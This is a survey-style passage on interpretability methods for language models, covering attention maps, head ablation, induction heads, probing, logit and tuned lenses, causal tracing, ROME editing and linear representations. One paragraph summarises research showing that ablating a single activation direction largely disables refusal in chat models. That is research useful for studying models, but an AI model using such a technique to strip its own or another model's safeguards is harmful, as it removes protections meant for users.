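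An attention map displays only the weights α. It omits the values, which determine what the head copies, and it can't show whether any later component uses the result. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, and their values are (0.1, 0) and (0, 5). The output is (0.09, 0.5), so most of it comes from the second token, which the map draws with a faint line. The map covers only the QK circuit, the part of a head that determines where it reads, and omits the OV circuit, the part that determines what it writes.

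Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that large attention weights can have little effect on a model's predictions. They ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through BERT, which has 144 heads in 12 layers. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the separator, a marker that divides one piece of text from the next. Evenly spread attention would have given each separator about 1/128. The researchers estimated from gradients that, from layer 5 onwards, changing the attention to separators would barely alter BERT's predictions. They suspect that a head attends to the separator when its usual function doesn't apply. For instance, one head links direct objects to their verbs, and in that head words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the separator.

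The same study made the best-known case for reading heads as grammatical units. Clark and colleagues treated the word that received the most attention as a head's prediction about grammar, and compared these predictions with human annotations of sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Their baseline always picked the word at one fixed distance, such as the next word, using whichever distance worked best.

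| Grammatical link | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the") to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All links together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

Some heads track particular links far better than the baseline, without being trained to. The last two rows are less impressive, and each figure is for the best of 144 heads. When the researchers trained a classifier on the attention maps of all heads, along with information about the words, it found the correct link for 77% of words. BERT's knowledge of grammar is therefore spread over many heads. The accuracy figures measure only where heads attend, so they don't establish that BERT uses these links to make its predictions.

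### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, asked whether the words with the highest attention weights are responsible for a model's output. They mostly studied BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text in both directions before a single attention step combines the results. One of their models classified a film review as negative, with most of its attention on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace held the rest of the model fixed and searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged. They found a set that put the attention on "was" and gave the same score. In many cases, shuffling the weights at random also had little effect on the output.

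Jain and Wallace also compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, one based on gradients and the other on deleting the word. For film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and the gradient measure was about 0.37 in a BiLSTM and about 0.65 in a simpler model that processed each word separately before the attention step. They suggest that the correlation is lower in the BiLSTM because its vector for one word can contain information about all the others. If so, the attention weight at the position of "waste" may partly reflect other words in the review.

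In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied that they accepted Jain and Wallace's results on correlation but objected to their search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had treated each weight as separate from the part of the model that computes it, and had searched for alternatives separately for each text. No actual model had produced the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

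They proposed four tests:

- **Equal weights.** They trained models that had to attend equally to every word. On news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so that task says little about attention either way.
- **Different starting points.** They retrained the same model from eight random starting points to see how much attention varies anyway. For one of the medical tasks, it varied considerably.
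- **Weights as a guide.** They gave the weights to a simpler network that sees each word in isolation. On film reviews, the original weights led to a score of 0.905, and weights that the simpler network learned for itself led to 0.888.
- **A complete rival model.** They trained whole models to match the original's outputs while attending differently. This worked, but the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. As a guide for the simpler network on film reviews, they scored only 0.700.

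The original attention weights therefore contain information about which words matter. But Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that models with different attention can give nearly the same outputs, and they advised against treating an attention map as the only true account of a decision. In their view, whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether the reader wants a plausible account or a faithful one.

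Neither paper tested transformer heads. In the models they studied, the attention step feeds directly into the output, whereas a transformer head's output may pass through many more layers. The problem of positions and words also applies to transformers. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 that processed a text about a trip to Zambia. The head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The head appears to link places that don't belong together, which a line between "Ivory" and "a" would not show.

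### Removing heads one at a time and together

Researchers can test directly whether a head matters by removing it. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads from BERT and from an English-to-French translation model. When they removed heads one at a time from one part of the translation model, only eight of the 96 removals made a statistically significant difference, and four of those eight improved the translations. Most layers also worked with a single head, as long as the other layers stayed intact.

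Michel and colleagues also removed many heads at once from across the whole model, starting with those they estimated to be least important. They could remove about 20% of heads from the translation model and 40% from BERT without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply beyond that. The paper therefore doesn't show that most heads are useless, though it is easy to misread that way. If two heads do the same work, either one looks dispensable as long as the other remains. Removing one head at a time therefore measures only what that head adds to all the others, which can be much less than what it does.

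Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe the move from looking at heads to intervening on them as a paradigm shift. However, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note in *Mechanistic?* that researchers still present attention patterns as showing which inputs matter, though they now back them up with causal tests more often.

### Induction heads

The best-known result of this newer work concerns sequences of the form A B … A, where the model should predict B. In the earlier example, where "Aunt" appears again after "Aunt Sally", two heads in different layers cooperate:

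1. At "Sally", the first head attends to the previous token and writes into the residual stream that "Aunt" came before.
2. At the second "Aunt", the other head's query matches positions that follow an earlier "Aunt". It finds the mark at "Sally" and attends there.
3. The second head copies "Sally" to the current position, which raises that token's score as the next word.

The second head is the induction head. Its attention map shows a line from "Aunt" to "Sally", but it doesn't show the first head's contribution, which the match depends on.

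Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined induction heads by a test on repeated sequences of random tokens. A head qualifies if, when a token repeats, the head attends to the token that followed it the first time and raises that following token's score. Because the tokens are random, the head can't rely on phrases memorised in training. The researchers proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to predict later tokens in a text better than earlier ones. They measured this ability as the difference in prediction error between the 500th and the 50th token.

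They followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed during a short early period, in which over 75% of the final in-context learning also appeared. One-layer models showed no such jump, as expected if the mechanism needs two heads in sequence. The researchers then changed the architecture so that each key could include the key from the previous position:

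k′ⱼ = g kⱼ + (1 − g) kⱼ₋₁

The model learns g, a number between 0 and 1, for each head. The change makes the first head unnecessary, because the key at "Sally" can now contain "Aunt" directly. One-layer models with this change did show the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models made only of attention layers, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

The evidence was weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not remove heads from their largest models, and had only 15 snapshots of each one's training. They acknowledged that a broader change, such as the model learning to combine layers at all, might have produced both induction heads and other mechanisms for in-context learning.

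They also found heads in a model with 13 billion parameters that passed the test on random tokens but did more than copy. One matched words across English, French and German. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier examples of the right category in a made-up sorting task. These cases suggest that induction could explain more than literal repetition, but they also show that a test for one behaviour reveals little about what else a head does.

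### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used heads to explain a complete behaviour in GPT-2 small. Given a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. The researchers identified 26 heads with seven main types of role. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) summarises two of these roles: name-mover heads produce the right name, and S-inhibition heads suppress the wrong one, the subject "John".

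Wang and colleagues tested whether the circuit behaves like the full model (faithfulness), contains all the heads the model uses for the task (completeness), and contains no heads it doesn't need (minimality). The results supported the explanation but also pointed to gaps. The behaviour is also narrow, since the prompts follow fixed templates and the correct answer is a single token. GPT-2 small gets only about 80% of such sentences right, so an account of how it finds the correct name doesn't explain the other fifth.

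### Where the head fails as a unit

Removing a head can change what other heads do. Mueller and colleagues list several studies, including the indirect-object study, in which other heads compensated for the removed one, an effect known as self-repair. Suppose a head adds 3 points to the score for "Mary", and another head raises its own contribution from 0 to 2 once the first is gone. The score falls by only 1 point, so the experiment measures only a third of the first head's normal contribution. Hu and colleagues add that the amount of self-repair varies with the input, so one fixed factor can't correct for it.

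A head can also do several unrelated jobs. Anthropic's researchers had studied one head in Claude Haiku 3.5 because it helps work out the width of a line of text. Luger and colleagues looked at it across a broad range of text and found that it also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and joins the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". Its queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three jobs. The pictures still gave an incomplete description. When the researchers tested successive years in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

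Such a head is polysemantic, but this implies less than it would for a neuron. A neuron always writes along the same direction, so later components can distinguish its meanings only by also reading other neurons. A head's output has many dimensions, so the head can write the result of each job in a different direction. Luger and colleagues therefore point out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition.

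A head that seems to do one narrow job sometimes does a broader one. Earlier work had named another head in the same model for selecting answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most contained such a question. In the examples that Luger and colleagues examined, the head copied whatever the model had marked as relevant, including the label in a sentiment task. They think the head probably does a single job, but they have no description of that job precise enough to test.

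One job can involve many heads. In the indirect-object circuit, for example, researchers can still describe the role of each head. A harder case would be a job that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. Luger and colleagues suspect that such jobs exist but know of no confirmed example in a real language model. A tool that shows one head at a time would be poorly suited to finding one.

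### Units smaller than a head

Several methods now split heads into smaller parts. On the input side, the score that a head assigns to a pair of positions before the weights are calculated is

s = xᵢᵀ W xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the residual-stream vectors at the two positions, and W combines the matrices that produce queries and keys. If a dictionary describes xᵢ as a sum of features fₐdₐ and xⱼ as a sum of features g_b d_b, the score becomes approximately

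s ≈ Σₐ Σ_b fₐ g_b (dₐᵀ W d_b)

Each term belongs to a pair of features, one at each position. Anthropic's researchers call this method QK attribution and describe it on the Transformer Circuits Thread. Luger and colleagues applied it to a head that attended from "gleam", at the end of a line of verse, to the line break after "dream". The largest term paired a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with one for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit copied the line break, as in literal induction. The head therefore used the usual induction mechanism but matched sounds instead of words, which the attention map could not have shown.

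Any faults in the dictionary carry over to this description, so other researchers look for units that fit attention more closely. By April 2025, *decomposing the qk circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary* had proposed training one transcoder for queries alongside another for keys. Ordinary training would use much of their capacity on differences between low attention scores, which all become weights close to zero. The method therefore reconstructs only the parts of the queries and keys that most affect the attention pattern.

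Newer work tries to do without such dictionaries. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a method that needs neither training nor an existing list of features. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) splits a head along axes calculated from its weights. In heads from the indirect-object circuit of Pythia, another language model, a few of these axes generally accounted for more of the attention as training progressed. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides the weight matrices into simpler components and studies how query and key components interact.

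Researchers also train SAEs on the outputs of attention heads. The usual design, from 2024, gives the SAE the outputs of all heads in a layer at once. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), which studies a model that matches pictures with text, instead uses a separate encoder for each head to avoid mixing their outputs. This makes it easy to assign features to heads, but a feature spread over several heads can no longer appear as one unit. The designer therefore has to decide in advance whether such features are possible, which is one of the open questions about attention.

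Other methods build sparse replacements for an entire attention layer, but their smaller units are not always better. One such method is Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), whose units Neuronpedia now displays beside transcoder features. Luger and colleagues note that attention-output SAEs, Lorsa and a related Anthropic method all use units that write along a single direction. Copying any token to the current position requires many directions, so these methods split induction into many features, while a head-level view shows it as one behaviour.

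### Which findings about heads have held up?

Later work has supported the account of induction heads. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all of them at once, so that no induction head could compensate for the loss of another. On artificial token sequences, the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads had little or no effect. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) derived the mechanism's weight structure for a simplified transformer, in which only three dimensions of the weights account for its emergence. The larger claim that induction heads produce most in-context learning in large models remains unproven, because success on artificial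 sequences doesn't show how much the heads contribute on ordinary text.

Knowing which heads mattered in the indirect-object circuit did not show researchers what information those heads passed on. Researchers had thought that the model identifies the right name by its position. SAEs trained on attention outputs later indicated that the model instead tracks whether a name comes before or after "and". In "John and Mary", the first name is also the name before "and", so both accounts predict the same attention and the same answer.

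The roles of heads also seem more stable than the heads that fill them. Hu and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training, tasks and model sizes, while the components that carried it out changed. A claim that a particular numbered head moves names may therefore hold only for one model at one point in its training, even if many models have a head that does the same job.

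## What do layer-by-layer tools lead researchers to conclude?

The neurons or heads within a layer work in parallel, but the layers run in a fixed order, each working on the output of the one before. A researcher who measures the same thing at every layer can plot the results as a curve against depth, and it is easy to read that curve as a timeline in which the model first does one thing and then another.

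To draw a layer-by-layer accuracy curve, a researcher picks a property with known labels, such as a word's part of speech, and runs labelled sentences through the model. The researcher then trains a separate probe on each layer's activations and plots how often each probe is right. A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the property. Every curve has a highest point, even if it is almost flat, so researchers can always rank several properties by the layer where their curves peak. The method therefore yields a location for each property and a sequence of stages, whether or not the model works in stages.

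### A language-processing pipeline in BERT

Older language software worked in fixed steps. It labelled parts of speech, analysed the grammar, found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and finally determined which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) reported much the same order in BERT's layers.

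They did not simply look for peaks, because information about a word may be spread over several layers. Instead, they trained a series of probes for each property. The first saw only the word vectors that enter layer 1, the next also saw the output of layer 1, and so on. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighting each by the gain in score it brought:

E = (1·Δ₁ + 2·Δ₂ + … + L·Δ_L) / (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_L)

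The "expected layer" is the average layer number, weighted by how much the score improves when each layer is added. Suppose a three-layer model scores 0.80 without any layer, then 0.90, 0.94 and 0.96 as the layers are added in order. The gains are 0.10, 0.04 and 0.02, so the expected layer is (1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.04 + 3 × 0.02) / 0.16 = 1.5. But the largest gain comes at layer 1, and the score is highest at layer 3. Layers 1 and 3 and the average of 1.5 are all reasonable answers to where the property is.

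Tenney and colleagues also trained a single probe on a weighted mixture of all layers and checked which layers received the most weight. In a 24-layer BERT, both measures put parts of speech first, followed by phrases, links between words, semantic roles and coreference. But for many properties, the gains were largest in layers 1 to 7, while the weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Individual sentences could also depart from the order. In "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto a city, and relabelled it an organisation only after identifying it as what was "smoked". Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory.

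Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the result but disputed what it meant. They measured how much text each example requires, such as the distance between two linked words, and found that longer examples often had a higher expected layer. When they compared examples of similar length, links between words always came earlier than names. The order reversed when the examples of links were long and the examples of names were short. Varying the lengths produced 196 rankings of seven tasks. That is under 4% of the 5,040 possible rankings, so the data rule out most orders, but they don't establish the classical one.

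The choice of summary also affects what researchers conclude. *Where Does Linguistic Information Emerge in Neural Language Models?* (Kunz and Kuhlmann, 2022) compares the layer with the highest accuracy and the layer with the largest gain over the previous one. The table gives averages for seven 12-layer BERT models, each trained on a different language.

| What the probe predicts | Layer with highest accuracy | Layer with largest gain |
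|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, where it is the word's usual one | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Part of speech, where it is an unusual one | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Position of the word's grammatical parent | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Position of the parent's parent | 6.7 | 2.1 |

Researchers who measure accuracy would conclude that the model handles unusual parts of speech later than usual ones, as one might expect, but those who measure gain would conclude that it handles them earlier. The order also varied between languages.

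*Amnesic Probing* (2020) used a different test: it removed a property from one layer's activations and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. Probes could read parts of speech at every layer with over 80% accuracy. Yet when the word was visible in the input, removing its part of speech did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, even though parts of speech are the first step of the supposed pipeline. For names, removal did the most damage in the late layers, which does fit the pipeline.

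Studies of newer models find some common order across layers but no fixed locations. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained probes on 25 models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Linear probes identified a word's dictionary form best in early layers, but accuracy fell less in later layers when the probe was a small neural network. For inflection, such as tense or number, linear probes scored between 0.9 and 1.0 in English at every layer, so researchers can conclude little from which layer scored highest.

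In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) studied 58 properties of words in ten models, including Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. They obtained each word's vector in three ways: from the word alone, from one fixed question, and as an average over 50 natural sentences. Results for words alone peaked in later layers, while results for words in context stayed at 80–90% of their maximum across much of the network. Changing the method shifted the results about as much as changing the model. Even so, across models, properties such as word frequency came earlier than emotional tone or concreteness. The evidence therefore supports this rough order better than any claim that a property belongs to a particular layer.

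### When does a model "decide" on a word?

The logit lens needs no labels. In 2020, the blogger nostalgebraist took the step that turns GPT-2's final vector into token scores, applied it to earlier layers as well, and found that the results gradually approached the final answer. In lighter notation than the original, the model's real output and the two lenses are

final scores = Norm(h + r) W

logit lens = Norm(h) W

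tuned lens = Norm(Ah + b) W

The vector h is the residual stream after some middle layer, and r is the sum of everything that later layers add to it. Norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W is the matrix that turns a vector into token scores. The logit lens sets r to zero. For the tuned lens, researchers train a matrix A and a vector b for each layer so that the lens's output matches the model's final output as closely as possible.

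The tuned lens's correction helps if layers represent the same word differently. Suppose W scores "Paris" by the first entry of a two-entry vector and "Rome" by the second, but a middle layer stores them in the opposite order and a later layer swaps them. A middle-layer vector of (0.1, 0.9) then represents "Paris", but the logit lens shows "Rome". The tuned lens can learn the swap and show "Paris".

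Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) introduced the tuned lens in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* because the logit lens failed on several models. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens showed nothing readable before layer 21, whereas the tuned lens gave plausible words much earlier. On two other models, the logit lens's top word was often the input token in more than half the layers. A researcher with only the logit lens might have concluded that GPT-Neo forms its prediction very late. Belrose and colleagues also removed the directions that most affected the tuned lens and found that doing so tended to affect the model's own output.

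*Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the lenses on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. These are some of its figures for how often each lens's top choice was correct:

| Layer | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first) | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| 6 | 10.8% | 19.0% |
| 7 | 17.0% | 24.6% |
| 8 | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| 11 (last) | 39.0% | 39.0% |

Accuracy first passes 10% at layer 6 with the logit lens and at layer 2 with the tuned lens. But the two lenses reach half of the final accuracy within one layer of each other, and accuracy rises fastest in the second half of the layers with both. So the two lenses show a similar general course of computation but differ on when an answer first appears. In some studies, the choice of lens makes little difference. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) repeated an analysis on 100 prompts with tuned lenses instead of the logit lens and found no sign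 of a significant effect on its results.

The choice of lens matters most in the early layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used the tuned lens to argue that models first guess common words and then refine those guesses. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, over 75% of the top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. The logit lens doesn't show the same early guesses. They may come from the tuned lens itself, because a lens trained to match the final output does best by predicting common words when h contains little useful information. Gupta and colleagues ran additional checks on the tuned lens, which they believe confirm that the results reflect information in the early layers.

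They also tested a second claim without a lens. On multiple-choice questions, the model seemed to gather the valid options in the first half of its layers and choose between them in the second. The researchers took the vector at the answer position from a sentiment task, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model worked on a question with options A to D. The model still gave a letter after early insertions but gave a sentiment word after late ones. The switch happened near the layer they had estimated with the tuned lens, which is good evidence that the lens tracks something real. But some switch was inevitable, because a vector inserted after the last layer completely determines the output. The experiment locates the change but can't by itself establish that the model works in two phases.

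*PatchLens* (2026) adds that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked word. Neither lens can therefore show that a model "decides" at a certain layer. Attempts to use the layer at which an answer settles have had modest results. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) used the tuned lens and found that models usually settle on wrong answers later than on right ones, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3.

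### Tracing a fact to the middle layers

Causal tracing changes activations instead of only reading them. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used it to find where GPT-2 XL stores facts. It is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model receives "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researchers record its activations and the probability of "Seattle".
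2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back the clean vector at one token and one layer, and let the model continue from there. They repeat this for every token and layer.

A vector's effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at the subject's last token, after layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, the peak effect was 6.6 points for MLP outputs and 1.6 for attention outputs.

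Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 also restores whatever earlier layers wrote at that token, so the peak there doesn't mean that layer 15 contains the fact. To separate the contribution of the MLP blocks, the researchers froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values and repeated the restoration. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while the effect of restoring higher layers barely changed. This supports a role for the MLP blocks in between.

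Meng and colleagues proposed that these middle MLP blocks add remembered facts about the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence. They also conjectured that any one of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well. Their account therefore places facts in a range of layers, even though one square in the heat map is brightest.

The location that tracing picks out depends on the experiment. *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT* (2024) traced the words for the relation instead of the subject and selected the MLP block in layer 5. Meng and colleagues found their results robust to different kinds of noise, but Hu and colleagues cite later work in which patching results varied with how researchers corrupted the input and measured the effect. According to *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), many traces of individual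 facts lack the pattern seen in the average.

*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) applied causal tracing to a two-layer toy model, found a higher score for the first MLP block, and took this as agreement with the earlier finding about early and middle layers. But with only two layers, one of them almost had to score higher, and a tool that compares layers will pick one out whether or not the fact is stored in a single layer.

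### Does tracing show where to edit?

If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, changing the weights there should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the second matrix of an MLP block, W, as a memory that returns a value when multiplied by a key. The key k is the block's vector of neuron activations at the last token of the subject. The new value v is an output vector that the researchers optimise until the model answers "Paris" instead of "Seattle". The edit is

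W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C records which keys commonly occur together, so that the edit disturbs other memories as little as possible. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. On a standard test, ROME produced the new answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 99.6% for ordinary training of a single layer. With a limit on how far the weights could change, that training produced the new answer 92.3% of the time, but only 47.2% on paraphrases of the edited statement, so carrying an edit over to other wordings is the harder test. ROME's edits carried over best at layer 18, close to the traced peak.

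That agreement was an average over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues found that tracing an individual fact hardly helps to choose the layer in which to edit it. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing had not located the fact, and the choice of layer predicted an edit's success far better than the tracing result did. Tracing was related to success in one variant of the editing task, but even there the layer was a much better predictor.

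One can defend tracing by arguing that the two experiments test different things. Suppose ten middle layers each add a little of "Seattle" to the residual stream. An edit to some other layer can add enough of "Paris" to outweigh them all, without touching the original memory. ROME optimises v to do this, with the rest of the model in place. Tracing could then correctly locate where the model recalls the fact, and the editing result would be unsurprising. But a successful edit would then no longer be evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer, and Meng and colleagues had used it as such evidence.

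It is also unclear how much of a fact such edits change. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* edited statements such as the one naming Canada's capital, and found that ROME did much worse on reversed statements and synonyms than on the edited wording. The paper concludes that these edits affect associations between tokens, which are sometimes brittle, more than they affect factual knowledge.

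Researchers nevertheless now commonly treat the conclusion about middle layers as background knowledge. Gupta and colleagues, citing the 2022 study, state that factual knowledge lies in the middle MLP layers, and use this to explain why early layers can only guess. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, however, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) judge that editing and intervention studies show that layers are too coarse a unit for dividing a network into its natural parts. They also mention evidence that some representations span several layers.

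Results for one model may not hold for another. In *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) intervened on punctuation tokens at each layer of GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma. In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for preserving performance at several layers, but the results differed starkly across the three models.

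## What do tools that read directions in the residual stream assume?

Tools that treat a layer's whole vector as one unit can't separate the pieces of information inside it, so many researchers look for directions within the vector.

### Finding a direction and testing it

The simplest way to find a direction is to take a difference of means:

v = μ_A − μ_B

Here μ_A is the average activation vector over inputs with some property, such as positive film reviews, and μ_B is the average over inputs without it. A linear probe instead learns to classify single inputs:

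p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + c)))

The vector h is the activation, and p is the estimated probability that the input has the property. Training adjusts c and the vector w, which is the direction.

A difference of means and a linear probe can give different directions for the same data. Suppose positive reviews have an average activation of (1, 1) and negative ones (0, 0), but within each group the second entry has ten times the variance of the first. The difference of means is (1, 1), which describes how the activations differ on average. The best linear probe points along (10, 1) because it is chosen to tell the groups apart, and the first entry is the more reliable clue.

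Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors in 2018, mainly for image models. They trained a linear classifier to separate pictures of a concept, such as stripes, from random pictures, and took the direction v perpendicular to the boundary between them. They then calculated

S = ∇g(h) · v

where g is the model's score for a class such as "zebra" and ∇g is its gradient. If S is positive, a small push towards "stripes" raises the zebra score. They reported the share of zebra pictures with a positive S, and compared it with the results for directions trained on random pictures.

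Researchers test a direction on the model's behaviour by steering along it or ablating it:

steering: h ← h + αv

ablation: h ← h − (v · h)v

The number α sets the strength, and the ablation formula requires v to have length one. Such tests matter because an accurate probe can mislead researchers. Joshi and colleagues point out that when a probe predicts from one layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, another concept in an earlier layer may affect both those activations and the refusal. They also cite work in which a probe was accurate but steering along its direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

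Refusal also shows how the choice of unit can affect a conclusion that has causal support. Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) computed the difference between mean activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 chat models. Ablating this direction largely stopped the models from refusing, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. The paper's title states that refusal "is mediated by a single direction". Tom Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for more directions and found that several independent directions, as well as cones of directions, controlled refusal. The first experiment showed that ablating one direction was enough to switch refusal off, but its method produces only one direction, so it couldn't show whether there were others.

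### Does a probe read the model or learn the task itself?

A probe trained on enough examples may learn a task that the model's activations do little to solve. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. For a probe that labels parts of speech, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label. Their measure, also called selectivity but unrelated to the selectivity of neurons, is

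selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested probes on ELMo, a language model from before BERT. A linear probe and a small neural network both identified about 97% of parts of speech correctly, but the neural network was much better at learning the random labels, so its high accuracy was weaker evidence about ELMo. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but the second-layer probes were substantially more selective, so which layer looked best depended on whether researchers used the control.

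Results like these favour linear probes, which have less capacity to memorise. But linear probes also restrict what researchers can find.

### The linear representation hypothesis

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, give one version of the linear representation hypothesis, which underlies probes, steering and SAEs. Each concept c has its own vector e(c), and an activation is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present:

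h = e(c₁) + e(c₂) + … + e(cₙ)

In one example, "dogs" has the vector (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" has (0.6, 1.8), so "dogs jump" has their sum, (2.6, 1.5). SAEs use a weighted sum.

A linear probe can't test this hypothesis on its own, because it returns a direction whatever the shape of the underlying representation. A successful probe shows that the property is linearly readable, but the model may store it in some other form. If the probe fails, the model may store the property in a curved form or not at all.

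Imagine a model that places the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle, with Monday at (1, 0). A probe that reads the first coordinate gives these values:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

With a cut-off at 0.8, this probe identifies Monday perfectly. Seven such probes would identify every day, and a researcher could report seven directions, one for each day, without noticing that the days form a circle. Steering along the first axis would also move activations off the circle. Pushing Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), towards Monday takes it through (0, 0.43), where no day lies.

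Joshua Engels and colleagues found such circles in real models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024). They grouped similar SAE dictionary features and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year formed circles. They also asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and changed the answers by moving the representation around the circle. The circles count against the idea that each concept is one line, but because a circle lies in a plane, they are compatible with a weaker version of the hypothesis in which a concept occupies a small flat subspace.

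Work from 2025 found more complicated curves. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported that three mid-sized language models represent a number roughly as a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude Haiku 3.5 represents the number of characters in the current line of text along a curve in a few dimensions. Attention heads, including the line-width head described earlier, rotate this curve to compare the count with the maximum width. A straight direction for "long line" would capture part of this but not how the model makes the comparison.

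Word order causes a different difficulty. Adding vectors gives the same result in any order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have identical representations. McCoy and colleagues propose that models combine each word with a vector for its role, such as subject or object. In the simplest case, with A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, the pair CA becomes (3, 1) and AC becomes (1, 3), whereas adding the numbers gives 4 for both. The general form is

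h = M(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

The vectors f represent the words, and the vectors r represent their roles. The symbol ⊗ denotes the table of all products of their entries, and M and b turn the sum of these tables into an activation vector. McCoy and colleagues fitted this equation to the representations of seven language models. When they replaced the original representations with the fitted ones, the models' behaviour was largely unchanged. They could also edit a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one.

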